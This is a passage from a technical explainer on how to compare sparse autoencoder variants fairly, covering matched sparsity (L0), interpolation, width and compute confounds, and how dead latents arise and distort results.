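The Gated SAEs added 30% to 48% less loss, despite having fewer latents. The paper also reports that Gated SAEs need about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction, and the MLP figures support this. The Gated SAE recovered 87.8% of the loss with 24.4 active latents per token, while a ReLU SAE needed 56.8 to recover 87.2%. The main text reports an improvement at every site, but the appendix mentions one exception among the MLP and residual-stream sites of Gemma-7B. On the residual stream at layers 6 and 27, most of the ReLU latents never fired, so those two comparisons are weaker evidence about the variants than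 the ones at layer 20.

Gao and colleagues compared TopK, ReLU, ProLU and Gated autoencoders on GPT-2 small. ProLU is an earlier relative of JumpReLU that learns its thresholds with a different approximate gradient. With 32,768 latents, TopK gave a lower squared error than ReLU and ProLU at the same L0, and about the same error as Gated. With 131,072 latents, it gave a lower splice-in loss than all three. Its lead over ReLU also grew with width when L0 was fixed at 128. On GPT-4, at an L0 of 128 and the same squared error, TopK again gave a lower splice-in loss than the other variants, though Gao and colleagues had less confidence in those runs than in the ones on GPT-2.

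Anthropic did not invent Gated or TopK SAEs, so its test of them is a useful check. In June 2024, Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly reported on the Transformer Circuits Thread that both reached a comparable squared error at a much lower L0 than standard SAEs. Both also produced more latents that fire on a large share of tokens, which Cunningham and Conerly considered a problem only at high L0.

**JumpReLU against Gated and TopK.** In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of attention and MLP layers in Gemma 2 9B, at layers 9, 20 and 31. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens. At the same L0, JumpReLU consistently gave a lower splice-in loss than Gated. It was at least as good as TopK and often slightly better. The researchers present these results as curves and claim only a "mild improvement" over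 existing methods. Part of that improvement is practical, since JumpReLU doesn't have to sort the scores. All the published results come from Gemma 2 9B, though the researchers mention similar preliminary results on Pythia.

Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with TopK and JumpReLU by training SAEs on a billion tokens from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. The SAEs had between 3,072 and 24,576 latents for GPT-2 small and 16,384 for Gemma 2 2B. They set $k$ to 16, 32 and 64. BatchTopK generally had lower squared error and lower splice-in loss than TopK on both models. It beat JumpReLU on both measures on GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B, its squared error was lower than JumpReLU's at every $k$, but its splice-in loss was lower only at $k = 16$.

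In these papers, the large, repeatable gain comes from moving away from the L1 penalty, and three groups found it on models from GPT-2 small to Gemma-7B. The differences among Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK are smaller and less stable. TopK matched Gated on one measure and beat it on another, and whether BatchTopK beats JumpReLU depends on the language model, the measure and the value of $k$. In each paper, the variant it introduced also matched or beat the others. People usually know best how to train the method they invented, which could produce a small lead even if nobody was careless.

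### The variants in current use

Most open suites from 2025 and 2026 include ReLU with L1 only as a baseline, if at all. Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, combines the JumpReLU activation with Matryoshka training. The SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues released with SAEBench include ReLU, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions, so that other researchers can compare them on the same language models.

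Researchers who train their own SAEs tend to choose BatchTopK. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* attributes this to BatchTopK being much easier to train than JumpReLU and having a reputation for being just as good. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (July 2026) uses BatchTopK for every SAE in its experiments, including the baselines.

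## Why compare at the same L0, and how is the match made?

Error falls as L0 rises in every variant. If two SAEs have different L0s, a difference in their error could come from the variant or simply from the number of latents used. Some invented figures show how this can mislead. Suppose researchers train variant A at two sparsity settings and variant B at one:

| SAE | L0 | Unexplained variance |
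|---|---|---|
| A, sparser run | 30 | 0.28 |
| A, denser run | 60 | 0.20 |
| B | 40 | 0.23 |

If a paper lists only the best error for each variant, A comes first with 0.20. But A needed 60 latents per token to get there, while B used 40. A fair comparison needs A's error at an L0 of 40, where nobody trained it. A straight line between A's two points, on a chart with logarithmic axes, gives an estimate:

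$$\log U_A(40) = \log 0.28 + \frac{\log(40/30)}{\log(60/30)}\,\big(\log 0.20 - \log 0.28\big),$$

which makes $U_A(40)$ about 0.24. At that L0, B has the lower error. The same line shows that A would need about 45 latents to reach the 0.23 that B reaches with 40.

### How much a mismatch matters

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their TopK SAEs for GPT-4 that gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. For an SAE with $n$ latents and $k$ active latents per token, trained until its error stops falling, the predicted unexplained variance is

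$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26 \ln k \,-\, 0.017 \ln n \,-\, 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085 \ln k}.$$

The first term shrinks as the SAE gets wider. Because the coefficient of $\ln k \ln n$ is negative, extra width helps more when $k$ is larger. The second term depends only on $k$, so it is the error that would remain no matter how wide the SAE became.

At a width of 131,072, the formula predicts an error of 0.419 for $k = 32$ and 0.374 for $k = 64$, so doubling the number of active latents cuts the error by about 11%. Raising $k$ from 32 to 36 cuts it by about 2%, to 0.411. Four extra latents per token could therefore account for all of a new variant's 2% lead, but not for a 30% lead. The formula describes TopK SAEs on one family of language models, and the slope may be steeper elsewhere, as it is in the invented example.

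### Ways to match L0

TopK, BatchTopK and Matching Pursuit make matching easy because the researcher chooses the number of active latents. If the other variant uses a penalty, the researcher can train it first, measure its L0 and set $k$ to that number.

When both variants use penalties, researchers usually train each one at several penalty strengths and compare the results. They can then pick the SAEs with the closest L0s. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did this for the interpretability ratings in *Jumping Ahead*, choosing the SAEs with L0s nearest to 20, 75 and 150. Bussmann and colleagues object that this led to direct comparisons between SAEs with significantly different sparsity. The objection seems to apply more to the ratings than to the reconstruction results, which *Jumping Ahead* presents as whole curves. Bussmann and colleagues had the same difficulty with their own JumpReLU baselines.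 They tuned three penalties per language model to get close to 16, 32 and 64 active latents, and left JumpReLU out of their comparison across widths because they could not hold its L0 fixed.

Instead of picking the nearest SAE, one can interpolate, as in the invented example. Gao and colleagues did this on logarithmic axes to estimate the error of the other variants at an L0 of exactly 128. Error falls more and more slowly as L0 rises, so on ordinary axes the true curve lies below a straight line between two points. Interpolating on ordinary axes therefore overstates the error of the interpolated variant and makes its competitor look better. In the invented example, it would give A an error of 0.253 instead of 0.244. For the GPT-4 formula, halfway between $k = 32$ and $k = 64$ on a logarithmic scale, ordinary interpolation overstates the error by about 1.2%, while logarithmic interpolation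 is off by less than 0.1%.

Interpolation also depends on the SAEs at both ends being well trained, because a poorly trained one gives a poor estimate for every L0 nearby. In the Gated SAE experiments, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found sites in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B where loss recovered did not rise steadily with L0, which they attributed to difficulties in training.

A controller avoids the sweep by adjusting the penalty during training until L0 reaches a target. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built one for *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark that trains SAEs on synthetic activations with known features. They used it on ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs to compare them with BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs at L0s between 15 and 45.

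Their controller multiplies the penalty strength $\lambda$ by a factor $m$, which it updates after every batch. It first smooths the measured L0, because single batches are noisy:

$$\bar{\ell}_t = 0.99\,\bar{\ell}_{t-1} + 0.01\,\ell_t,$$

where $\ell_t$ is the L0 of batch $t$. It then computes the size of the adjustment from the distance to the target $\ell^*$:

$$\Delta = 0.0003 \cdot g \cdot \tanh\!\left(10\,\frac{|\bar{\ell}_t - \ell^*|}{\ell^*}\right).$$

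The controller multiplies $m$ by $1 + \Delta$ when the smoothed L0 is above the target, which increases the penalty, and by $1 - \Delta$ when it is below. The factor $g$ is normally 1, but it drops to 0.01 when L0 is already moving towards the target, which keeps the controller from overshooting.

Suppose the target is 25 and the smoothed L0 stays at 30. The relative distance is 0.2, so $\Delta$ is about 0.00029. The penalty would barely change from one batch to the next, but it would double in roughly 2,400 batches, a small fraction of the run's total of about 195,000.

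A controller can only match the quantity it measures. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) describes a similar controller that raises $\lambda$ when sparsity is worse than a target and lowers it otherwise, but it measures sparsity by the sum of the latents' values, not by the number that fire. Two latents with values 3 and 2 have the same sum as five latents with values of 1, so two SAEs held to the same target could have quite different L0s.

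It also matters when in training an SAE reaches its target L0. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), an earlier paper on how the choice of L0 affects the learned features, reports that the decoder directions take many training steps to adjust after L0 changes. An SAE that reached its target only near the end of training might therefore have the target L0 but a dictionary suited to a different one. Matching requires only that the two SAEs have the same L0, not that this L0 be correct for the language model.

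**Target-L0 losses.** The JumpReLU loss described earlier, which penalises the squared gap between the number of active latents and a target, builds the match into training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues write it for one token at a time. If $N$ is the number of latents that fire on a token and $T$ is the target, the average penalty over all tokens splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{N}{T} - 1\right)^2\right] = \left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[N]}{T} - 1\right)^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(N)}{T^2}.$$

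The first part is zero when the average L0 is on target, and the second is zero only when every token has the same number of active latents. If an SAE fires 10 latents on half the tokens and 90 on the rest, its average L0 is 50, but with a target of 50 the penalty is still $0.64\lambda$. Applied this way, the loss pushes a JumpReLU SAE towards the uniform allocation of TopK.

*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) takes the average before squaring, so only the first part remains and the count can vary freely between tokens. The method fine-tunes an already trained SAE towards a chosen fraction of its original L0. Training uses a smooth approximation to the count, so the true L0 must still be measured afterwards. The paper reports that an ordinary L1 penalty, at any strength, only moved the fine-tuned SAE along the original SAE's sparsity–reconstruction curve.

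**Changing L0 after training.** Raising $k$ in a trained TopK SAE to match another SAE's L0 can put it at a disadvantage against one trained at that L0. Gao and colleagues found that error kept falling when they raised $k$ slightly above its training value, then rose substantially as they raised it further. Training with an extra reconstruction error, computed with four times as many latents, largely removed the problem but slightly worsened the result at the original $k$.

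*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) extends this with HierarchicalTopK, which trains a single SAE to reconstruct at many values of $k$. One such SAE, trained for values up to 128, matched or beat TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately at 32, 64 and 128. The comparison covered a dense range of L0s up to 128, but the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs were at their best only at the values they were trained on, so those three values are the fairest test.

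### Measuring L0 after training

Whichever method researchers use, they need to measure L0 on text that neither SAE saw in training, with each SAE running as it would in use. The L0 they measure may differ from the $k$ or target chosen for training.

BatchTopK is the clearest case because it replaces the exact count with a fixed threshold after training. More than $k$ latents per token will pass the threshold in a batch with high scores, and fewer will pass in a batch with low scores. These differences may not cancel out, especially on text unlike the training text. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* estimates its threshold from statistics gathered during training, so the threshold may also be out of date if the weights keep changing while those statistics accumulate.

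Suppose a BatchTopK SAE trained with $k = 32$ fires 36 latents per token once the threshold is in place. By the GPT-4 formula, the four extra latents would lower its error by about 2%. If a researcher plotted this error at an L0 of 32, the improvement would look like an advantage of BatchTopK. Plotting the error at 36 avoids the problem, as long as the researcher measures error and L0 on the same tokens with the same firing rule.

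L0 also depends on which tokens are counted. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured their SAEs on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, excluding padding and the markers for the start and end of a text. BatchTopK often fires only one latent on a start marker. If one token in 128 were such a marker, a BatchTopK SAE that averaged 32 active latents over all tokens would average 32.2 over the rest. A TopK SAE would average 32 either way. The difference would be larger with shorter texts.

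Some papers report only the intended L0. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained several SAE variants on Llama-3.1-8B and set the JumpReLU target to the $k$ of the other variants. Their table of SAEs lists $k$ for each of these but not the resulting L0, and for the L1 SAEs it lists only $\lambda$. At a width of 65,536, the L1 SAE with the largest penalty explained 96.1% of the variance, and the two with smaller penalties explained 84.4% and 86.7%. A larger penalty should normally give a sparser code and a worse reconstruction. Without the L0s, a reader can't tell whether the best of the three was unusually dense or something else differed in its training.

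### What else has to be equal

Matching L0 is only useful if the SAEs are also alike in other ways that affect error, most obviously width. As the first section showed, an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation with one latent per token and explain nothing. Gao and colleagues say that comparing error across widths is unfair even at ordinary sizes, because a wider SAE has a looser bottleneck. Identifying one latent among 131,072 takes 17 bits, and among 262,144 it takes 18, so each active latent in the wider SAE can carry more information about the activation.

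Under the GPT-4 formula, increasing the width from 131,072 to 196,608 at $k = 32$ lowers the predicted error by about 3%. The narrower SAE would need between 39 and 40 active latents to reach the same error. A 50% difference in width can therefore affect the error more than a mismatch of four latents.

Both SAEs should also train on activations from the same layer and the same text, prepared in the same way. The number of training tokens should normally be the same too, but SAEs of different widths may not be equally close to convergence after the same number of tokens. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for error to level off on GPT-2 small grew roughly as $n^{0.6}$, where $n$ is the SAE's width, so doubling the width requires about 50% more tokens. The largest learning rate that worked also fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Each SAE should be checked separately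 to see whether it has finished training.

Equal settings can still favour one variant. The right width for the window from which JumpReLU learns its thresholds depends on the scale of the activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used 0.001, which suits activations with an average squared length of one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 1.0 for synthetic activations with an average length of 28, after tuning JumpReLU for their data. Copying either width to the other setting would probably produce a poor JumpReLU SAE, and the comparison would then provide little evidence about JumpReLU itself.

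Bussmann and colleagues trained all their SAEs with the same learning rate and gave JumpReLU a window of 0.001. They varied the JumpReLU penalty to match L0 but report no search over the window or the learning rate. The fairest approach is to give each variant a similar number of trial runs and report the number. Few researchers can do this at every width and L0, so the baseline often gets less tuning than the new method.

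The variants need different amounts of compute to train, even when width and tokens are equal. Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave their ReLU baselines extra width to offset the 50% more compute needed to train Gated SAEs. This probably made the comparison harder for Gated SAEs than one at equal width, where they found that Gated SAEs led by more. In practice, training Gated SAEs usually took well under 50% longer, because much of the time went on running the language model to produce activations or reading saved ones from disk.

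Matching Pursuit is a bigger problem because it scores all the latents again after each choice. A direct implementation with 25 active latents makes 25 times as many comparisons as a normal encoder, and this extra computation remains when researchers use the SAE after training. However, Matching Pursuit has no separate encoder matrix, so at the benchmark's width of 4,096, with activations of 768 entries, it has about 3.1 million weights, compared with 6.3 million in a standard SAE.

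When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso held width and training samples equal, Matching Pursuit gave the best reconstruction. This is a fair comparison of how well the variants reconstruct with 4,096 latents, but it doesn't show which makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute. No single way of weighing width, parameters and compute against one another suits every purpose, so researchers need to state which of them they held equal.

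### What an average L0 hides

How an SAE distributes its active latents over tokens can change its error even when the average L0 stays the same. The two-token example used earlier to explain BatchTopK shows this. Suppose the first token's activation is a sum of perpendicular directions with coefficients 5, 4 and 3, and the second's is a sum with coefficients 2, 1 and 0.5. Assume the mean activation is zero and that a TopK SAE and a BatchTopK SAE both have a perfect dictionary. With $k = 2$, TopK keeps two latents on each token, while BatchTopK keeps three on the first and one on the second.

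| | TopK | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Average L0 | 2 | 2 |
| Squared error, first token | 9 | 0 |
| Squared error, second token | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Unexplained variance, pooled | 16.7% | 2.3% |
| Unexplained variance, averaged per token | 11.4% | 11.9% |

BatchTopK has a far lower pooled error than TopK because it assigns latents to the tokens where they remove the most error. But TopK has a slightly lower error when each token counts equally. BatchTopK tends to give more latents to activations with high scores, which are often those with larger norms, and these dominate the pooled error. Which variant has the lower error can therefore depend on whether errors are pooled or averaged per token, even when L0 matches exactly.

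The distribution of active latents per token also affects how easy a token is to interpret. In their work on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues let the count vary so that complex tokens would get more latents and simple ones fewer. This may well describe the activations better, but a token with more than 80 active latents is much harder to interpret than one with 32. A histogram of active latents per token, or at least the median and a high percentile, would show whether a lower average error comes with a few tokens that have very many active latents.

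### One matched point or a whole curve

A comparison at one L0 holds only for that L0. The sparsity–reconstruction curves of two variants may cross, so one variant could have the lower error at an L0 of 30 and the higher error at 100. Karvonen and colleagues therefore advise anyone proposing a new SAE method to train several SAEs with L0s from 20 to 200, alongside directly comparable baselines. Results on many of their feature-quality tests depend strongly on sparsity, and a consistent lead across the range is less likely to be noise than a lead at one point.

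The SAEs of Bhalla and colleagues show how much can depend on the chosen point. Their paper studies how SAEs represent concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature or colour, and does not set out to rank variants by reconstruction. But its table includes four variants at the same width of 32,768 and the same three intended L0s. Subtracting explained variance from one gives these errors:

| Variant | $k = 64$ | $k = 128$ | $k = 256$ |
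|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.148 | 0.139 | 0.138 |
| BatchTopK | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.117 |
| Matryoshka | 0.153 | 0.149 | 0.125 |
| JumpReLU | 0.159 | 0.154 | 0.133 |

TopK is second at an L0 of 64, first at 128 and last at 256. A paper that reported only one column could therefore present it as the best or the worst of the four, depending on the column. Comparing the columns also reveals that BatchTopK has the same error at 64 and 128, whereas the GPT-4 formula predicts a fall of about 9% at this width. Random variation between runs, unequal training or a difference between intended and actual L0 could explain this. Until the cause is known, leads of a few thousandths in this table are weak evidence.

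Repeated runs help separate such variation from real differences. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAEs with different random seeds at each L0, and for most variants the spread was too small to see on their charts. They could do this quickly because they used synthetic data, which takes 15 to 20 minutes per SAE on one H100 graphics processor. Repeating every run on a large language model takes much more compute, so researchers can often manage only one run per point on a curve.

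Any claim about how many latents a variant saves also requires a curve. In the invented example, the line between A's two points shows that A needs 45 latents to match B's 40, which a single comparison at 40 could not show.

A comparison at one matched L0 can be enough when the gap is large and the reader cares about that L0. In the Gemma-7B residual-stream comparison described earlier, the Gated SAE had about half the splice-in loss of the ReLU SAE, and the L0 difference of 0.2 latents per token could not plausibly explain that gap.

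## What are dead latents, and how do they distort a comparison?

A dead latent is one that no longer fires, or never did. It still counts towards the SAE's width but adds nothing to any reconstruction. Two SAEs with the same width and L0 can therefore have very different numbers of working latents. For example, if 40% of the latents in an SAE of width 16,384 are dead, about 9,830 are left. In a TopK SAE with $k = 32$, the 32 active latents for each token would all come from those 9,830. The L0 would still be 32, so a chart of error against L0 would not show that any latents were dead.

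### How long a latent has to stay silent

No finite amount of text can prove that a latent will never fire. Researchers therefore choose a number of tokens and count a latent as dead if it fires on none of them. Gao and colleagues use 10 million training tokens, following Anthropic. Minegishi and colleagues use 1,000 training steps, which is about 8.2 million activations at their batch size of 8,192. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) uses 256,000 examples during training and 100,000 held-out examples afterwards. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a million synthetic samples in their experiments on dead latents in SynthSAEBench.

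The choice matters most for latents that fire rarely. If a latent fires on each token with probability $p$, independently of the other tokens, its chance of staying silent for $N$ tokens is

$$(1 - p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

For three rare latents, this gives the following chances of being counted as dead:

| Window | Fires once in 100,000 tokens | Once in a million | Once in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
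| 100,000 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 256,000 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 1 million | under 0.1% | 37% | 90% |
| 10 million | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 37% |

A latent that fires once in a million tokens would usually count as dead over a sample of 100,000 tokens, but almost never over 10 million. Real text makes this miscounting more likely because rare subjects cluster. A latent for chess notation might fire hundreds of times in one document and then not fire again for millions of tokens.

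A short window can still be adequate for a small SAE. The average latent fires on a share of tokens equal to L0 divided by the width. Most of the SAEs that Simon and colleagues trained had 8,192 latents and $k = 64$, so the average latent fired on one token in 128. They found the death rate levelled off by about 100,000 examples for activations from language, vision and biology models. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with about 2 million latents and $k = 32$, so the average latent fired on roughly one token in 65,000. Over 100,000 tokens, about a fifth of the latents that fire at this rate would be silent by chance.

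The window can also affect training. Gao and colleagues revive dead latents with an auxiliary loss that acts on any latent that has not fired for 10 million tokens. They describe one firing per 10 million tokens as, in some sense, the lowest rate a latent can have in their SAEs. With a much shorter window, the loss would also act on useful latents for rare subjects. A fair comparison therefore needs the same window and the same evaluation text for both SAEs, and a death rate reported without its window is hard to interpret.

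### Why a dead latent stays dead

Training changes a latent only on tokens where it fires. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the reconstruction error on one token. The gradients of the squared error for latent $i$ are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -2 z_i\, e, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = -2\,(d_i \cdot e)\, g_i\,(x - b_{\text{pre}}),$$

where $d_i$ is its decoder direction, $w_i$ is its encoder row, and $g_i$ is 1 if the latent fires and 0 if it does not. When the latent is silent, $z_i$ and $g_i$ are both zero, so both gradients vanish. If it is silent on every token, training has no information about how to improve it. It can only come back if something else in the SAE changes, such as the shared offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ or the other latents.

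A latent can die if its score is negative on every token, because the ReLU then always sets it to zero. In a TopK SAE, a latent with positive scores can also die if its score is never among the $k$ highest. Similarly, a JumpReLU latent can die if its score never reaches its threshold.

### Latents that are dead before training

Simon and colleagues found that the same TopK set-up left almost no latents dead on GPT-2 but 72% dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. They traced most of the difference to the mean activation. In some models, a few entries of the activation have large values that hardly change from token to token. These differ from the massive activations described earlier, which occur on only a few tokens.

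Suppose one entry of the input vector is always close to 1,000, and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. Training starts with random encoder rows of length 1 and offsets of zero. If a latent's encoder row has a weight of 0.01 on the large entry, that entry adds about 10 to the latent's score on every token. The other entries together change the score by about 1 in either direction, so the latent always fires. If the weight is −0.01, the large entry subtracts about 10, and the latent never fires.

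More generally, a latent's score at the start of training is the sum of a constant part and a part that depends on the token:

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation. Simon and colleagues measure the relative size of the two parts with the ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|},$$

where $\sigma$ is the vector of standard deviations of the activation's entries. A high $\gamma$ means that the constant part dominates.

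The ratio leads to a formula for the death rate. For random encoder rows in $d$ dimensions, the constant part varies between latents with a standard deviation of about $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$. For a given latent, the other part varies between tokens with a standard deviation of about $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$. Over $N$ tokens, its highest value is roughly $C$ standard deviations above zero, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100,000 tokens, $C$ is about 4.26. A latent never gets a positive score if its constant part lies further below zero than this highest value can make up for. The share of such latents is

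$$P(\text{never positive}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

In a TopK SAE, a latent also has to rank among the top $k$ on at least one token. When $\gamma$ is high, nearly the same $k$ latents win on every token, because their constant parts are the largest. The score needed to win is then about $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$ standard deviations of the constant part, and the share of latents that never reach it is

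$$P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

With $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, $t_k$ is about 2.42. At $\gamma = 15$, $C/\gamma$ is 0.284, so the formulas give $\Phi(-0.284)$, or 39%, and $\Phi(2.136)$, or 98.4%. The 98.4% includes the latents whose scores are always negative, so only about 130 of the 8,192 latents ever fire.

| $\gamma$ | Never positive | Never in the top 64 of 8,192 |
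|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98.4% |
| very large | 50% | 99.2% |

The prediction for $\gamma = 15$ agrees well with what happened for AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3, a protein model. Both have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and both started with about 98% of their latents dead.

Simon and colleagues tested the formulas on 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the death rate was 0.82 for latents with scores that were never positive and 0.89 for latents that never reached the top $k$. Deaths also rose steadily when they increased $\gamma$ in synthetic activations, which is stronger evidence than the correlations that the mean causes the deaths. The formula for scores that are never positive overestimated deaths by 5 to 15 percentage points in some layers of protein models. Activations there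 sometimes lie much further from the mean than a normal distribution predicts, and the rare tokens with these activations make some latents fire that the formula counts as dead.

These correlations describe SAEs before training, and latents can revive later. Simon and colleagues report that they could train SAEs with no dead latents for every language model in their suite. This is reassuring for most comparisons in this field, but the finding covers only one middle layer each of GPT-2, Pythia-410M and ModernBERT-Large, with 8,192 latents. SAEs for language models can also start with many dead latents. At layer 20 of ModernBERT-Large, 34.5% were dead before training.

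### Latents that die during training

Much wider SAEs can end up with mostly dead latents even on GPT-2. When Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with about 2 million latents on GPT-2 small without remedies for dead latents, up to 90% were dead. Their method sets the offset to a central value of the activations before training, so the mean activation is an unlikely cause. Most of these latents probably died during training.

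Simon and colleagues studied several ways latents can die. A learning rate that is too high can push latents permanently below zero in a few steps. A strong L1 penalty has a similar effect. The largest of four penalties killed about 80% of the latents in an SAE that started with none dead. Variants with a penalty can therefore have more dead latents at low L0, and may look poor there partly for that reason.

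The optimiser can also kill latents. Adam, the usual choice, keeps a running average of each weight's past gradients. If a latent doesn't fire for many steps, this average goes out of date, and the next time it fires, the update can be disproportionately large and silence the latent again.

### Remedies and their limits

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic introduced resampling, an early remedy for dead latents. At intervals during training, they gave dead latents new weights that pointed towards activations the SAE reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues resampled four times in each training run for their ReLU, Gated and ProLU baselines on GPT-2 small. These baselines had about as many dead latents as the TopK SAEs, or fewer, so dead latents do not explain why TopK outperformed ReLU in their results.

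**Ghost gradients**, a method by Jermyn and Templeton, also from Anthropic, builds a separate reconstruction from the dead latents and uses it to give them a gradient. The gradient's size depends on the exponential of a latent's score, and a score of −10 gives a factor of about 0.00005. This may be why Simon and colleagues found that the method did not fix deaths caused by a large mean.

**AuxK.** Gao and colleagues train dead latents to reconstruct whatever the working latents missed. On each token, they take the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead latents with the highest scores and use them to predict the error $e = x - \hat{x}$:

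$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2, \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z_{\text{dead}}.$$

They add this term to the main loss with a small weight, typically 1/32, and usually set $k_{\text{aux}}$ to 512. The extra term increases training compute by about 10%. Minegishi and colleagues call the same formula "Ghost Grad", so the name given in a paper may not identify which remedy was used.

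The version of AuxK that Simon and colleagues studied applies a ReLU to the scores of dead latents, so a latent whose scores are always negative still gets no gradient. Such a latent can revive only when the SAE's offset moves towards the mean activation. When Simon and colleagues froze the offset, none of these latents revived. Learning the offset is slow when the mean is large. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 have the same $\gamma$, but AlphaFold3's mean activation is about 160 times as large. After the same amount of training, 98% of the latents were still dead on AlphaFold3 and 83% on ESM3.

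When $\gamma$ is moderate, AuxK also keeps some working latents from dying. Early in training, a few latents fire on every token and learn to reproduce the mean. Their values then fall, which lets other latents into the top $k$ but also pushes some working latents below zero. At $\gamma = 20$, these new deaths cancelled about half of the revivals. AuxK prevented most of these deaths at $\gamma = 20$ but not at $\gamma = 30$.

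Gao and colleagues initialize each latent's encoder row parallel to its decoder direction. Each latent then scores highest on activations that its decoder direction can help reconstruct, which probably makes its first updates more useful. They attribute most of their reduction in dead latents to this initialization and the AuxK loss together.

The most direct way to deal with a large mean is mean-centring, which sets the offset to the mean activation before training so that the constant part of every score is zero. Simon and colleagues found that this cut the share of dead latents at the start of training from 83% to almost none on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. They recommend using the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to the activations), because a few extreme tokens can pull the ordinary mean away from the rest. At layer 20 of ModernBERT-Large,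 centring on the ordinary mean raised the share of dead latents from 34.5% to 88.3%, while centring on the geometric median reduced it to zero.

Centring doesn't help if a few directions contain nearly all the variance. In Evo1, a genomic model, four of 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance, and only latents aligned with them can reach the top $k$. After centring, 73% of the latents were still dead at the start of training. Rescaling the activations so that every direction had equal variance prevented this.

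In 2024, Gao and colleagues reported that 7% of the latents were dead in their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4. They also cite an Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive, so about 65% were dead. The two SAEs differed in their language model, variant and training, so we can't credit the gap to any one remedy for dead latents.

### What dead latents do to a comparison

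The number of latents that still fire is the SAE's *effective width*. The GPT-4 formula from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much error a loss of effective width causes, if an SAE with dead latents performs like a healthy one with the same number of working latents. For a width of 16,384 and $k = 32$, it predicts the following:

| Share dead | Working latents | Rise in unexplained variance |
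|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15,237 | 0.7% |
| 20% | 13,107 | 2.2% |
| 40% | 9,830 | 5.3% |
| 70% | 4,915 | 13% |

With 40% of latents dead, the predicted error rises from 0.507 to 0.534. The SAE would need about 51 active latents per token, rather than 32, to bring its error back to 0.507. A researcher could match two SAEs' L0s exactly and still mistake this difference in the share of dead latents for a large saving in active latents.

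The actual damage may be greater because the surviving latents can also be worse. At layer 24 of ESM3, Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts each SAE captured with at least one latent. A mean-centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100, while an uncentred one with 8,192 captured only 73. Some of the uncentred SAE's working latents probably used their capacity to reproduce the mean, which carries no information about any particular protein.

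Dead latents also affect averages over latents. SynthSAEBench (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) scores each latent on how well its firing predicts a known feature, then averages over all latents. A latent that never fires scores zero. If the working latents averaged 0.88 and 10% of all latents were dead, the overall average would be 0.79. An average over only the working latents would stay at 0.88, even though the SAE covered fewer features, so readers need to know which average a paper reports.

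SAE variants usually differ in how they prevent dead latents, which makes it more likely that one SAE in a comparison will have more of them than the other. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs normally train with the AuxK auxiliary loss, while SAEs with an L1 penalty often have no auxiliary loss. This doesn't necessarily put L1 SAEs at a disadvantage. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had no problems with dead latents in theirs as long as they raised the penalty gradually during the first third of training. Without this gradual increase, a comparison with BatchTopK could have measured the benefit of AuxK as well as the difference between the firing rules.

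### Two results that dead latents distorted

In December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues reported an early SAEBench finding that turned out to be misleading: ReLU SAEs had less *feature absorption* than other variants. Absorption occurs when a specific latent replaces a general one on some inputs. For example, a latent for words that start with S may fail to fire on "short" because a latent for that word already includes the "starts with S" direction. The general latent then has exceptions that are hard to predict.

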